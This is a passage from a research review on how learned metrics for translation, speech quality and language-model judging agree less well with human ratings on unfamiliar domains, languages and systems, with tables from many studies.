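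The results were different for whole systems. Soft pairwise accuracy on news was typically between 0.85 and 0.91, close to human agreement. On the medicines documents, the GPT-4o judge stayed at that level, while the learned metrics ranged from 0.74 to 0.87. On the plant logs, two people agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96 or more, but the metrics reached only 0.78 to 0.87.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that noise in single ratings hides the metrics' weakness on segments. If two people agree only slightly more than chance, a metric can match that level of agreement without being very good. Four people had rated each German translation of the news and medicines texts, so the team could test this by averaging the ratings.

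| Tie-aware accuracy, English–German | News | Medicines documents |
|---|---|---|
| One person against another | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Average of two people against average of two others | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Metrics against one person | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Metrics against the average of four people | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Averaging the human ratings made them more consistent by about the same amount in both domains, but it improved the metrics' agreement with them twice as much on news as on medicines documents. The gap in the metrics' agreement between news and medicines grew from 0.04 to 0.07. People also agreed with each other slightly more on news, by 0.02 before averaging and 0.03 after, so perhaps 0.04 of the final 0.07 is due to the metrics, which is a real but small difference.

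The team also averaged the scores of four metrics, but this brought no meaningful gain. Averaging cancels errors only when they are independent, so the four metrics' errors must largely be the same. Agreement from three other metrics is therefore little reassurance that a learned metric works in a new domain.

Few projects can afford four raters per translation. As a cheaper way to reduce noise, Schmidt and colleagues averaged the scores of several segments translated by the same system and compared these group averages. With groups of three, agreement between people on German news rose from 0.55 to 0.70, and the metrics' agreement with people rose with it. On the plant logs, agreement between people approached 1 as the groups grew, but the metrics' agreement with people levelled off near 0.8. The gap therefore grew from 0.04 on single segments to about 0.20.

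Grouping segments also showed how little the single-segment test could detect. The team included a control metric that scores the translation without using the source, so it cannot check whether the meaning is right. On single segments, the GPT-4o judge did no better than this control in any domain, but with groups of six or more it was ahead by about 0.08. Apparent robustness on single segments is weak evidence if the test cannot distinguish a judge that uses the source from a metric that ignores it.

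### Which systems the metrics misplaced

Random errors shrink as groups grow, so a metric that levels off at 0.8 must be consistently wrong about some systems. The German results for the plant logs show which ones. The scores below are standardised, so 0 is the average of the five systems listed.

| System | Rater A | Rater B | Score-trained metrics | Remedy | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
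| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.70 |
| DeepL | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Azure | 0.40 | 0.55 | −1.33 | −0.44 | −0.81 |
| Tower-Instruct | −0.77 | −1.27 | −0.62 | −1.61 | −1.16 |
| X-ALMA | −1.55 | −1.09 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

Both raters ranked Microsoft's Azure translator well above X-ALMA, an open-source system. All the metrics ranked X-ALMA above Azure, and the score-trained metrics ranked Azure last. With five systems, there are only ten pairs to compare. The score-trained metrics get three pairs wrong by rater A's ranking and two by rater B's, for accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8. The plateau in German is thus the result of a few misplaced systems, and a different set of systems could have produced a much larger or smaller gap.

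The medicines documents had a similar reversal. People rated DeepL at 0.41 and X-ALMA at −1.55, but the score-trained metrics gave DeepL −1.20 and X-ALMA 0.34. On news, the same metrics ranked the two systems in the same order as people did. Schmidt and colleagues did not find this preference for X-ALMA in Korean or Chinese. They suggest that X-ALMA and the metrics may share more training data in German, or that X-ALMA's training may have rewarded the same qualities that raise metric scores. The second explanation would be metric interference, though it would not explain why the metrics ranked X-ALMA correctly on news.

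GPT-4o scored its own translations of the logs higher than either rater did, but the score-trained metrics also scored those translations higher than the raters did. On the medicines documents, GPT-4o's score for its own translations fell between the scores from the two groups of raters. The data therefore do not clearly show that GPT-4o favours its own work.

### Scores too low on the logs

The same data allow a rough measure of the score advantage. Schmidt and colleagues standardised human and metric scores and compared their averages in each domain. On the plant logs, the score-trained metrics' scores were 0.37 standard units below human scores, averaged over the three language pairs, and the gap was between 0.30 and 0.45 in each pair.

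The score-trained metrics underrated the log translations even though people had rated these far lower than the others. This strengthens the result, because a metric that simply pulled all its scores towards the average would have overrated them. The score-trained metrics' errors closely followed those of the control metric, which is not given the source text. This suggests that they penalised unusual-looking language.

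Remedy did the opposite, overrating the logs by 0.30 to 0.48 and underrating the medicines documents by 0.28 to 0.39. This may be because Remedy learns from which of two translations people prefer, and such comparisons contain little information about whether translations in one domain are better than those in another. A metric that didn't capture the difference in quality between the domains would overrate the poor log translations and underrate the good medicines ones. The GPT-4o judge's scores had no consistent bias and were typically within 0.15 of people's.

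xCOMET also marks the words that it considers wrong, so the team could see where the low scores came from. Precision is the share of the text marked by xCOMET that people also marked, and recall is the share of the text marked by people that xCOMET found.

| Domain | xCOMET precision | xCOMET recall | Two people, precision | Two people, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
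| Medicines documents | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Plant logs | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Dividing recall by precision shows roughly how many characters xCOMET marks for each character that people mark. The ratio is about 1.7 on news and 3.5 on the logs. xCOMET found most of the real errors in the logs mainly because it marked so much of the text. F1, which combines precision and recall, would have hidden this because it was slightly higher on the logs (0.32) than on news (0.28).

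Rater error could explain part of the gap. The German raters were students with experience in language annotation, not chemists, so they may have missed wrong technical terms. The human scores would then be too high, and some of the 0.37 would be due to the raters' mistakes. However, the raters agreed more about where the errors were in the logs than in news, which makes widespread guessing unlikely.

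Schmidt and colleagues also made a two-dimensional plot of the vectors from xCOMET's last layer before the scoring step. The points clustered much more by domain than by quality. This fits the idea that xCOMET uses the domain as a cue, but it is the weakest evidence in the study, because any language model represents what a text is about and the scoring step could ignore that information.

### How much of the 2024 result survives

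Schmidt and colleagues reanalysed two language pairs from the biomedical data and raised several objections. The most serious is that BLEU works better in some domains than others. They compared it with a baseline that scores every pair of translations as a tie. BLEU beat this baseline by nearly 20 percentage points on English–Russian biomedical text, but only marginally on WMT news. Biomedical writing is literal and formulaic, so a good translation is more likely to use the same words as the reference.

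Comparing a learned metric's lead over a baseline across domains cannot measure the size of its loss, because the result depends too much on the baseline. In the taus that Zouhar and colleagues published, BLEU rose from 0.134 on WMT to 0.213 on biomedical text, while TER fell from 0.140 to 0.100. COMET-22's lead over BLEU dropped from 0.170 to 0.056, but its lead over TER rose slightly, from 0.164 to 0.169.

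The carefully corrected biomedical references may also have made the baseline more accurate. In the 2025 WMT results, Lavie and colleagues found that BLEU and chrF ranked systems much less accurately in language pairs with poor references than in pairs with good ones. The difference was about 0.15, compared with 0.04 for COMET-22. Better references in one domain can therefore shrink a learned metric's lead even if the metric works equally well in both domains.

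The other objections concern ties. The 2024 study used plain Kendall's tau, which gives no credit for recognising that two translations are equally good. In the Chinese–English biomedical data, so many translations were free of errors that no metric consistently beat the constant baseline. When Schmidt and colleagues averaged scores over small groups of segments, most metrics did better than random scores again, so the segment scores contained useful information that the original test was too noisy to reveal.

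Some of the 2024 evidence does not depend on the surface baseline. COMET-QE and the source version of Prism both work without references. From WMT text to biomedical text, COMET-QE fell from 0.294 to 0.205, while Prism rose from 0.121 to 0.267. Both were evaluated against the same ratings, with the same ties, and only COMET-QE had been trained on WMT ratings. Ties could still affect the two metrics differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

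The experiment with added biomedical ratings is more reliable because it compares versions of one metric on one test set, so neither BLEU nor the mix of error-free translations can explain why tau rose from 0.287 to 0.328. The 2024 study is therefore good evidence that COMET lacked something that ratings from the new domain could supply, but its estimate of how much worse learned metrics become in a new domain is much less reliable.

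### Later WMT results

Later competition results give less support to the 2022 claim. In 2025, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore led the three best groups of metrics on single segments, and none of them is trained on human ratings. YiSi-1, an embedding metric, had a tie-aware accuracy of 0.558, compared with 0.539 for COMET-22 and 0.530 for MetricX-25, a newer learned metric. The differences were larger for whole systems, where YiSi-1 scored 0.791, COMET-22 0.709 and CometKiwi 0.526. A control metric that uses only the source text, and so gives every system the same score, scored 0.509.

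Domain is only one possible cause. Lavie and colleagues point out that the organisers had deliberately chosen difficult texts and long segments, and that the test included a wider range of languages and of translation quality than before. They could measure the effect of one other cause, metric interference, by leaving out the systems whose developers might have tuned them on automatic metrics. Without those systems, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. The gap between them shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so most of it came from those systems.

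Some systems in the 2025 data also translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Metrics had rarely been used to score this kind of error before. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify translations that people had given fewer than 10 points. For Serbian, a second human rater reached an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 reached 74%, COMET-22 reached 42% and chrF reached 17%. Since chrF is not a learned metric, the problem is not limited to learned metrics.

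For 2026, *Hy-MT3* also gives separate results for segments and whole systems. The system measure is again soft pairwise accuracy. The segment measure is new and comes from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025). It is the Pearson correlation between human and metric score differences, where each difference is between two translations of the same segment.

| Metric | Reads a reference | Segments | Systems |
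|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (prompted judge) | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF on segments and behind it on systems, but the new kinds of reference that year may have helped or hurt either metric. They don't affect the comparison between Gemini, the judge, and CometKiwi, since neither uses a reference. Gemini was far ahead on both segments and systems.

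These averages mix domains with new languages and longer segments, so they cannot isolate the effect of domain, though the underlying ratings might. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a public release of 102,060 rated items from 48 systems, which researchers can match to documents by domain. Only 19.2% of segment-system pairs have more than one rating, so researchers comparing domains would mostly have to group segments rather than average multiple ratings of the same output.

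### Film catchphrases

Creative text is a harder test than technical text, because a good translation may have to depart from the literal meaning. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) studied 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote as jokes. In one, a kindergarten director dressed as a wolf introduces himself with a menacing rhyme. Claude Opus 5.5 translated the line accurately but without the rhyme. It produced a rhyming version when given a short explanation of why the line is funny.

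Two language models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, translated the subtitles into English under six conditions, ranging from no help to approved translations of the famous lines. A human evaluator scored the lines without knowing which condition had produced them. For each film, Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the human ranking of the conditions with each metric's ranking.

| Average rank correlation with the human evaluator | GPT-6 Sol, full text | GPT-6 Sol, famous lines | Opus 5.5, full text | Opus 5.5, famous lines |
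|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | −0.18 | −0.67 | 0.08 | −0.55 |
| xCOMET | −0.30 | −0.31 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| MetricX-24 | −0.31 | −0.61 | 0.07 | −0.25 |

Some failure on the full text is unsurprising, since a few dozen lines hardly affect an average over thousands. But even on the famous lines alone, the metrics tended to score translations made without help higher than those made with the explanations, the reverse of the human ranking. For GPT-6 Sol, nearly every random shuffling of CometKiwi's scores matched the human ranking better than its real scores did. Zamaraeva and colleagues attribute this to the metrics favouring wording that stays close to the source, a bias other researchers have also found with idioms.

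The study had only one human evaluator, who scored one translation per condition for these two models and no ordinary dialogue for comparison. An agreement advantage therefore cannot be calculated from it, and each film's correlation is unreliable because it is based on only six conditions. Correlations across individual lines depend less on the number of conditions, and the three metrics' line-level correlations with the evaluator's scores were between 0.04 and 0.20.

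Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem by itself. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored whole translations, its average correlations with the human evaluator's scores were −0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and −0.32 for Opus 5.5. When it scored only the famous lines and had an approved translation and explanation of each, the averages were 0.80 and 0.73. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because the evaluator had approved those translations and explanations herself.

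## Do similarity, factuality and speech metrics behave the same way?

Learned metrics for speech and for other kinds of text also tend to agree less well with people on unfamiliar data. Most of the studies report only agreement, so readers can't tell from them whether scores also became too high or too low. Speech researchers usually publish the size of the errors too, so speech is the best field for comparing the loss of agreement with the shift in scores.

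### Poor outputs in training, good ones in testing

BLEURT compares an output with a reference, using the language model BERT. Its developers, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, expected text generation systems to improve over time, so that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to separate the best systems of 2019. They created such a shift artificially. They sorted translations from WMT 2017 by human rating into ten equal groups, from *B* = 1 (worst) to *B* = 10 (best), and kept each translation with a probability that depended on its group:

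training set: 1/*B*^α  test set: 1/(11 − *B*)^α

With α = 0, every translation is kept. With α = 3, about 84% of the training set comes from the worst tenth and about 84% of the test set from the best tenth.

Every metric's tau fell as the test translations got better and closer together in quality, including BLEU's and BERTScore's. Skewing the training set caused a separate drop for a version of BLEURT made by fine-tuning BERT directly on the ratings. Its tau fell below BERTScore's at α = 1 and below BLEU's at α = 1.5.

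The standard version has an extra training stage in between. Sellam and colleagues altered Wikipedia sentences by replacing or dropping words, or by translating the sentence into another language and back. They paired each altered sentence with its original and trained the model on 6.5 million of these pairs to predict, among other things, the pair's BERTScore and whether one sentence follows from the other. This version fell below the baselines only at α = 3.

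But the skewed training sets were also smaller, with about 1,600 translations at α = 1 and only 640 at α = 3, so some of the damage may come from having too few ratings. A second experiment makes this plausible. It used 4,677 rated pairs of output and reference from WebNLG, a competition in which systems turn lists of facts about buildings, cities or artists into short descriptions. Without the extra stage, BLEURT needed about a third of these ratings to beat the baselines on most of the qualities people had rated, whereas with the extra stage it was competitive after 836.

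A third version of BLEURT, which had the extra stage and WMT ratings from 2016 to 2018 but no WebNLG ratings, did about as well as BERTScore. The translation ratings were therefore usable on a new task, but they gave BLEURT no clear lead over a metric that needs no ratings.

### A metric without ratings as a yardstick

*INSTRUCTSCORE* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model to list the errors in a text, then converts the list into a score using the usual MQM penalties. GPT-4 generated the training errors, so the metric used no human ratings. On Chinese–English translations from WMT 2022, it roughly matched COMET-22 and MetricX on e-commerce, conversation and social media, but did clearly worse than them on news.

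Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the news ratings in the other metrics' training data. A weakness in INSTRUCTSCORE on news seems a less likely explanation, because it still beat all the other metrics in the comparison that had not been trained on ratings. The result is good evidence that COMET-22 and MetricX have an advantage in agreement with human ratings on news, although they also differ from INSTRUCTSCORE in design.

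The type of system being evaluated can affect a metric's accuracy as much as the subject of the text. The faithfulness models FactCC and DAE use copying from the source as a cue, so they could misjudge a newer summariser that copies less, even on familiar articles. As with BLEURT's skewed ratings, testing on output from older systems would not reveal the problem.

### Tasks that no metric was designed for

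In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 48 existing metrics and tested them on five tasks. Some of the metrics were designed for simplified sentences or chatbot answers, but none for product descriptions, code completion or travel plans. The table gives Kendall's tau with human feedback.

| Method | Simplified sentences | Chatbot answers | Product descriptions | Code completion | Travel plans |
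|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| Trained combination of existing metrics | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| Small model fine-tuned on the task | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.223 |
| Prompted judge (Qwen3-32B) | 0.294 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| AutoMetrics (Qwen3-32B) | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

Although Ryan and colleagues used human feedback to choose the best existing metric for each task, the chosen metrics averaged 0.287 on the first two tasks and only 0.135 on the other three. But the other three tasks may be harder. For code, where the feedback was whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, no method scored above 0.16.

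AutoMetrics provides a check on this. It has a language model write criteria for the task, adds existing metrics that look relevant, and fits the weights to fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. On product descriptions it reached 0.382, more than on either of the first two tasks. The feedback there was predictable, and the existing metrics had missed much of what people cared about. The travel result is less reliable because it rests on only 72 plans, and AutoMetrics scored −0.034 on the same task with GPT-4o-mini instead of Qwen.

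The small fine-tuned model was trained on feedback from all five tasks, so they were all in-distribution, and its higher average on the nominally unfamiliar tasks (0.109 compared with 0.058) does not test domain shift. Its one high figure, 0.223 for travel plans, has a margin of error of 0.20. On the other tasks it barely agreed with people, which shows that in-distribution training does not guarantee a good metric.

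### A shifted scale or a lost ranking

In a typical speech test, several listeners rate each recording from 1 to 5, and the average is its mean opinion score. Researchers train models to predict this score from the recording alone. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025) counts test data as in-domain only if the recordings and ratings come from the same listening test as the training data. Every listening test has its own speakers, systems, listeners and instructions, so nearly all practical use is out-of-domain by this definition.

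A predictor can rank recordings correctly and still have a larger error than one that ranks them backwards. Suppose listeners give three recordings scores of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. One predictor gives them 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, so its ranking is perfect but its mean squared error is 2.25. Another gives them 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9, which reverses the ranking but has a mean squared error of only 0.24.

Real predictors show both patterns. In *MOS-Bench*, Huang, Cooper and Toda (2024) trained the same type of model separately on eight datasets and tested each version on 17 test sets. Four of the eight versions are enough to show the contrast. Rank correlation here means Spearman's, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores.

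| Training set | Average rank correlation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA (distorted speech and calls) | 0.631 | 0.642 |
| PSTN (telephone calls) | 0.624 | 0.737 |
| TMHINT-QI (noisy Mandarin) | 0.591 | 1.333 |
| SOMOS (synthetic English) | 0.380 | 1.192 |

The models trained on PSTN and TMHINT-QI ranked recordings almost equally well, but the TMHINT-QI model had nearly twice the squared error. The model trained on SOMOS had a slightly smaller error than the TMHINT-QI model but ranked recordings far worse. A developer who needed to rank recordings but compared only the errors would wrongly choose the SOMOS model over the TMHINT-QI model.

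### How much of the error a conversion could remove

We can use an earlier study to estimate roughly how much of the error comes from the scale. In *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a predictor on a listening test of 187 English speech systems, then tested it on three other listening tests, before and after fine-tuning it on a third of each new dataset. On unseen recordings from the original listening test, the predictor had a squared error of 0.227 and a rank correlation of 0.866.

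| New listening test | Error before | Rank correlation before | Error after | Rank correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese synthetic speech | 3.672 | 0.559 | 0.356 | 0.840 |
| Japanese synthetic speech | 1.200 | 0.423 | 0.352 | 0.667 |
| English, "human or machine?" | 1.498 | 0.491 | 1.073 | 0.558 |

An error of 3.672 means the scores were typically off by 1.9 points, on a scale only 4 points wide. Predictors of this kind tended to score the Chinese speech too low and the "human or machine?" recordings too high. In the last test, most recordings had only one rating, which limits how well any predictor can do, even after fine-tuning.

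If a predictor's scores have a Pearson correlation of *r* with the ratings, then

squared error ≥ σ²(1 − *r*²)

where σ² is the variance of the ratings. The best linear conversion of the scores, which shifts and stretches them to fit, brings the error down to exactly this limit. Cooper and colleagues do not report σ² for the Chinese test, but their results put a ceiling on it. After fine-tuning, a larger model had an error of 0.235 and an *r* of 0.879, so σ² can be at most 0.235 / (1 − 0.879²), or 1.03.

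Before fine-tuning, the predictor in the table had an *r* of 0.553. A linear conversion fitted to the Chinese ratings would therefore have cut its error from 3.67 to at most 1.03 × (1 − 0.553²), or 0.72. Fine-tuning cut it to 0.36. So at least 89% of the error that fine-tuning removed came from a difference in scale, which a linear conversion would also have corrected. But a linear conversion could not have raised the rank correlation from 0.559 to 0.840, as fine-tuning did.

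Judging by error alone would favour the older predictor MOSNet, even though it ranked the same Chinese recordings less accurately than the newer model. MOSNet's squared error was 0.823, compared with 3.672 for the newer model, mainly because it gave every recording a similar score. Its rank correlation was 0.402, compared with 0.559 for the newer model.

### The VoiceMOS challenges

The VoiceMOS competitions tested whether predictors can rank whole speech systems in a new listening test. In 2022, the organisers gave teams 136 rated recordings of Chinese speech, and the best team reached a rank correlation of 0.979 on the rest. The next edition was harder because, for three of its four test sets, listeners had not yet rated the recordings when the teams received them (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023*).

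| Test set | Ratings of similar data available | Best team | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, main voice | No | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| French, second voice | No | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Converted singing | No | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Noisy Mandarin | Yes | 0.95 | 0.63 |

A different team won each of the four, and nobody could have known in advance whose predictor to trust, so the average better indicates what a user of an existing predictor can expect. Cooper and colleagues also reran two top systems from 2022 without changes. Both scored above 0.5 on the main French voice and below 0.35 on the second, although the language and the task were the same. Three teams had the opposite pattern. The recordings of the second voice contained reverberation, which may have affected the predictions.

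Singing had the highest average, although it looked like the largest change of domain and no team reported training on it. People can evidently misjudge how far apart domains are. The organisers suggest that singing converters and speech systems share many components, so their faults may sound alike.

The noisy Mandarin set included two speech enhancement methods that were missing from the training data. Several teams overrated both methods when the background noise was babble, and several underrated one of them with other kinds of noise. The overall correlations don't show these uneven errors, which can change the ranking of systems.

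In 2024 the organisers had listeners re-rate recordings from 2022, this time alongside only the better systems. Huang reports that predictors did much worse on the new ratings than on the originals. The recordings were identical, so unfamiliar audio cannot be the cause. Listeners change their standard when the poor systems are removed, as the earlier experiment with 11 top systems showed, and systems of similar quality are also harder to rank. Either or both could explain the result.

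### Holding out one dataset at a time

In *WTMOS*, Duman and Dirik (2026) left each of five speech datasets out of training in turn and compared the results with those of a model trained on a random mixture of all five. The model used fixed features from a pre-trained speech network, and all figures are for single recordings.

| Test dataset | Error, held out | Error, mixed in | Rank correlation, held out | Rank correlation, mixed in |
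|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VoiceMOS 2022 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| VoiceMOS 2023 (singing) | 2.53 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| VoiceMOS 2024 | 1.08 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| VoiceMOS 2025 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The penalty ranges from almost none to severe. For singing, the same calculation as before suggests that a linear conversion could cut the error from 2.53 to about 0.9 or less, so most of the increase again comes from a difference in scale. But the rank correlation also fell by almost half. The mixed figures somewhat overstate performance, because a random split puts recordings from the same systems in both the training and test data.

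The singing recordings come from the same competition that teams had found fairly easy in 2023. The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the 2023 figures compare averages over 80 recordings per system, which cancel much of the noise in single scores. A predictor can therefore be useful for ranking singing systems even if it is too unreliable to judge one song. The teams also used different models and training data.

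In *ProxyMOS*, Trokunov, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested eight public predictors on English recordings that software had cleaned up and on Russian synthetic speech, and found much lower rank correlations on the Russian speech. WhiSQA, the best on the English recordings, fell from 0.773 to 0.466. Distill-MOS fell less, from 0.748 to 0.613, and took first place. The Russian recordings had a median of only three ratings each, and averages that noisy lower every predictor's correlation, but noise alone is unlikely to explain why WhiSQA dropped from first place to fourth. Neither set was used to train the predictors, so this compares two new domains and doesn't directly measure how much better predictors agree with human ratings on data like their training data.

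Trokunov and colleagues then trained a model, also called ProxyMOS, on the combined scores of four of these predictors. Its rank correlation was 0.636 on single Russian recordings and 0.951 on averages for 38 ways of producing the speech. But it pulled scores towards the middle of the scale, giving natural speech 3.99 where listeners gave 4.45, and the worst synthetic speech 2.48 where listeners gave 1.61. A company could use it to choose between speech systems, but a quality cut-off of 2.4 would let through speech that people consider very poor.

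### Where broader training narrowed the gap

Speech is the only one of these fields with good evidence of a large score shift, and its predictors often rank less accurately as well. The experiments on BLEURT, INSTRUCTSCORE and AutoMetrics found weaker agreement but did not measure whether scores moved up or down. The evidence on faithfulness models also concerns mainly ranking. Text metrics may also shift in scale in new domains, but hardly any of these studies checked.

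Extra pre-training helped BLEURT but, in the biomedical experiments, did not help COMET. This may be because the two kinds of pre-training taught different things. BLEURT's trained it to compare pairs of sentences, which it has to do in any domain. The extra training for COMET's underlying model covered biomedical language, and COMET still had to learn from news ratings how to turn that knowledge into scores.

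In speech, the simplest remedy was to combine rating datasets. Huang and colleagues trained one model on all eight of their training sets, and its average rank correlation was 0.692, compared with 0.631 for the best model trained on a single set. The average squared error fell from 0.642 to 0.440, but this drop was not statistically significant because results varied so much between test sets.

The variety of the training data seems to matter as well as its size. Training on a random tenth of the combined data, about 11,000 recordings, gave a smaller error than training on any single dataset of similar size. SOMOS has more than 11,000 recordings, but they come from synthetic voices modelled on one speaker, and training on it gave the worst ranking of all. NISQA, the best single dataset, covers many kinds of distortion. It transferred better than datasets made up of synthetic speech systems,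 even though it includes none.

Huang and colleagues also tried AlignNet, a model that learns a separate conversion for each dataset's scale. It did worse than simple pooling, with a rank correlation of 0.640 and an error of 0.564. AlignNet has to score each new recording on one of the known scales, and it often matched recordings to scales by language instead of by type of speech. For example, it scored most French synthetic speech on the scale of a Chinese dataset of noisy or distorted speech.

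Part of the gain from pooling may come from familiar test data rather than better generalisation. Four of the 17 test sets come from datasets that were in the combined training data but not in NISQA. An average over only the test sets that were new to both models would be a fairer measure of how much pooling helps in a new domain.

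## Do language-model judges avoid the problem?

Language-model judges can rate almost any kind of text, but that does not protect them from the weakness that translation and speech metrics show in new domains. Fine-tuned judges learn from a particular set of judgments, as COMET does, and they lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions and answers. Prompted judges have no such set, but their agreement with people still varies by domain and language, and outsiders cannot check what their training data contained.

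### When the systems under test improve

A judge trained on the answers of today's language models will soon have to assess answers from better models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how this change affects judges. They treat questions and responses as drawn from two distributions, and vary one while holding the other fixed.

The questions and their known answers came from two datasets, DeepScaleR, with 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to philosophy. Several language models, called generators, answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the older, weaker generators were right in 17% to 26% of attempts and the strong ones in 42% to 50%. The judge read each question with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator and picked the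 one it judged correct. It got credit only if it was right with the answers in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) using three recipes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate correct judgments written by GPT-4o. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make a correct judgment more likely than an incorrect one for the same pair of answers. The third recipe combines both. The researchers trained one version of each judge on weak generators' answers and another on strong generators' answers. No judge trained on answers from its own base model, because judges can favour their own outputs.

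The study's main measures are differences in accuracy:

**Future-proofing** = weak-trained judge on strong answers − weak-trained judge on weak answers

**Refresh advantage** = strong-trained judge on strong answers − weak-trained judge on strong answers

**Backward compatibility** = strong-trained judge on weak answers − weak-trained judge on weak answers

For example, these are the accuracies of Mistral-24B with the combined recipe, on DeepScaleR questions that were not in its training set:

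| Judge | Weak answers | Strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, only prompted | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on weak answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on strong answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Its future-proofing is −6.2 percentage points, its refresh advantage is 5.9 and its backward compatibility is −2.9. The next table gives the same measures for all nine combinations of base model and recipe.

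| Base model | Recipe | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
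| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |
| Average | | −3.6 | 4.1 | −1.1 |

### Harder answers or unfamiliar ones?

Every judge has negative future-proofing, but the training data may not be the cause, because a strong model's mistakes could be harder to spot. The prompted base models also did worse on strong answers, by 3.5 points on average, almost the same as the 3.6 points for the weak-trained judges. The refresh advantage is better evidence of an effect from training data because it compares two judges on the same answers, and it was positive in all nine cases.

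Weak-trained judges were 3.6 points more accurate on weak answers than on strong ones, and strong-trained judges were 1.6 points more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones. If strong answers are harder by the same amount for both groups of judges, the difficulty raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second, and averaging cancels it. The average, 2.6 points, is therefore a rough estimate of the agreement advantage, the gain in accuracy on familiar answers. On MMLU-Pro, where the study covers only the two Mistral-family models, the same calculation gives 1.0 point.

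Both estimates are small compared with the benefit of training the judge at all. The Mistral-24B judge trained only on weak answers judged 65.2% of strong answers correctly, compared with 38.0% for its base model. An outdated fine-tuned judge can still be much better than the same model used with only a prompt.

Singh and colleagues write that larger judges gain more from fresh data, and cite a gain of 7.6 points for Mistral-24B with DPO. Their results table lists a gain of 4.4 points for that judge and 7.6 points for the smaller Ministral-8B with the combined recipe, so the evidence that larger judges gain more is weak.

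They also gave the DPO judges trained on weak answers one more pass of training on strong answers, and found that this made them more balanced than judges trained on either kind alone. But on new DeepScaleR questions, the extra pass raised accuracy on strong answers by only 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and did not raise it for Ministral. Training from scratch on strong answers had raised it by 4.3 to 7.0 points.

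### Familiar questions with new answers

The judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new generators. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on newly generated answers to questions from its training set and on answers to questions it had never seen, using generators of the same strength as in training. Across all judges, accuracy was 4.9 points lower on unseen questions for DeepScaleR and 2.8 points lower for MMLU-Pro. The largest drop was from 81.3% to 71.1%, for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with the combined recipe.

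The prompted base models lost only 0.3 and 0.8 points on the unseen questions, so those questions were hardly more difficult. A likely explanation is that the judges had learned the answers to the training questions and could recognise a correct final answer without following the reasoning, although the study did not test this. A benchmark that shares questions with a judge's training set can therefore overstate the judge's accuracy, even if every response is new.

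The unseen questions still came from the same dataset as the training questions. A judge trained on maths might lose more accuracy when it assesses legal answers.

### Fine-tuned judges as classifiers

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger change of test, in which each of four fine-tuned judges was tried on the others' test sets. The first three columns below give the percentage of correct choices between two answers, and the last gives Pearson's correlation with scores for single answers.

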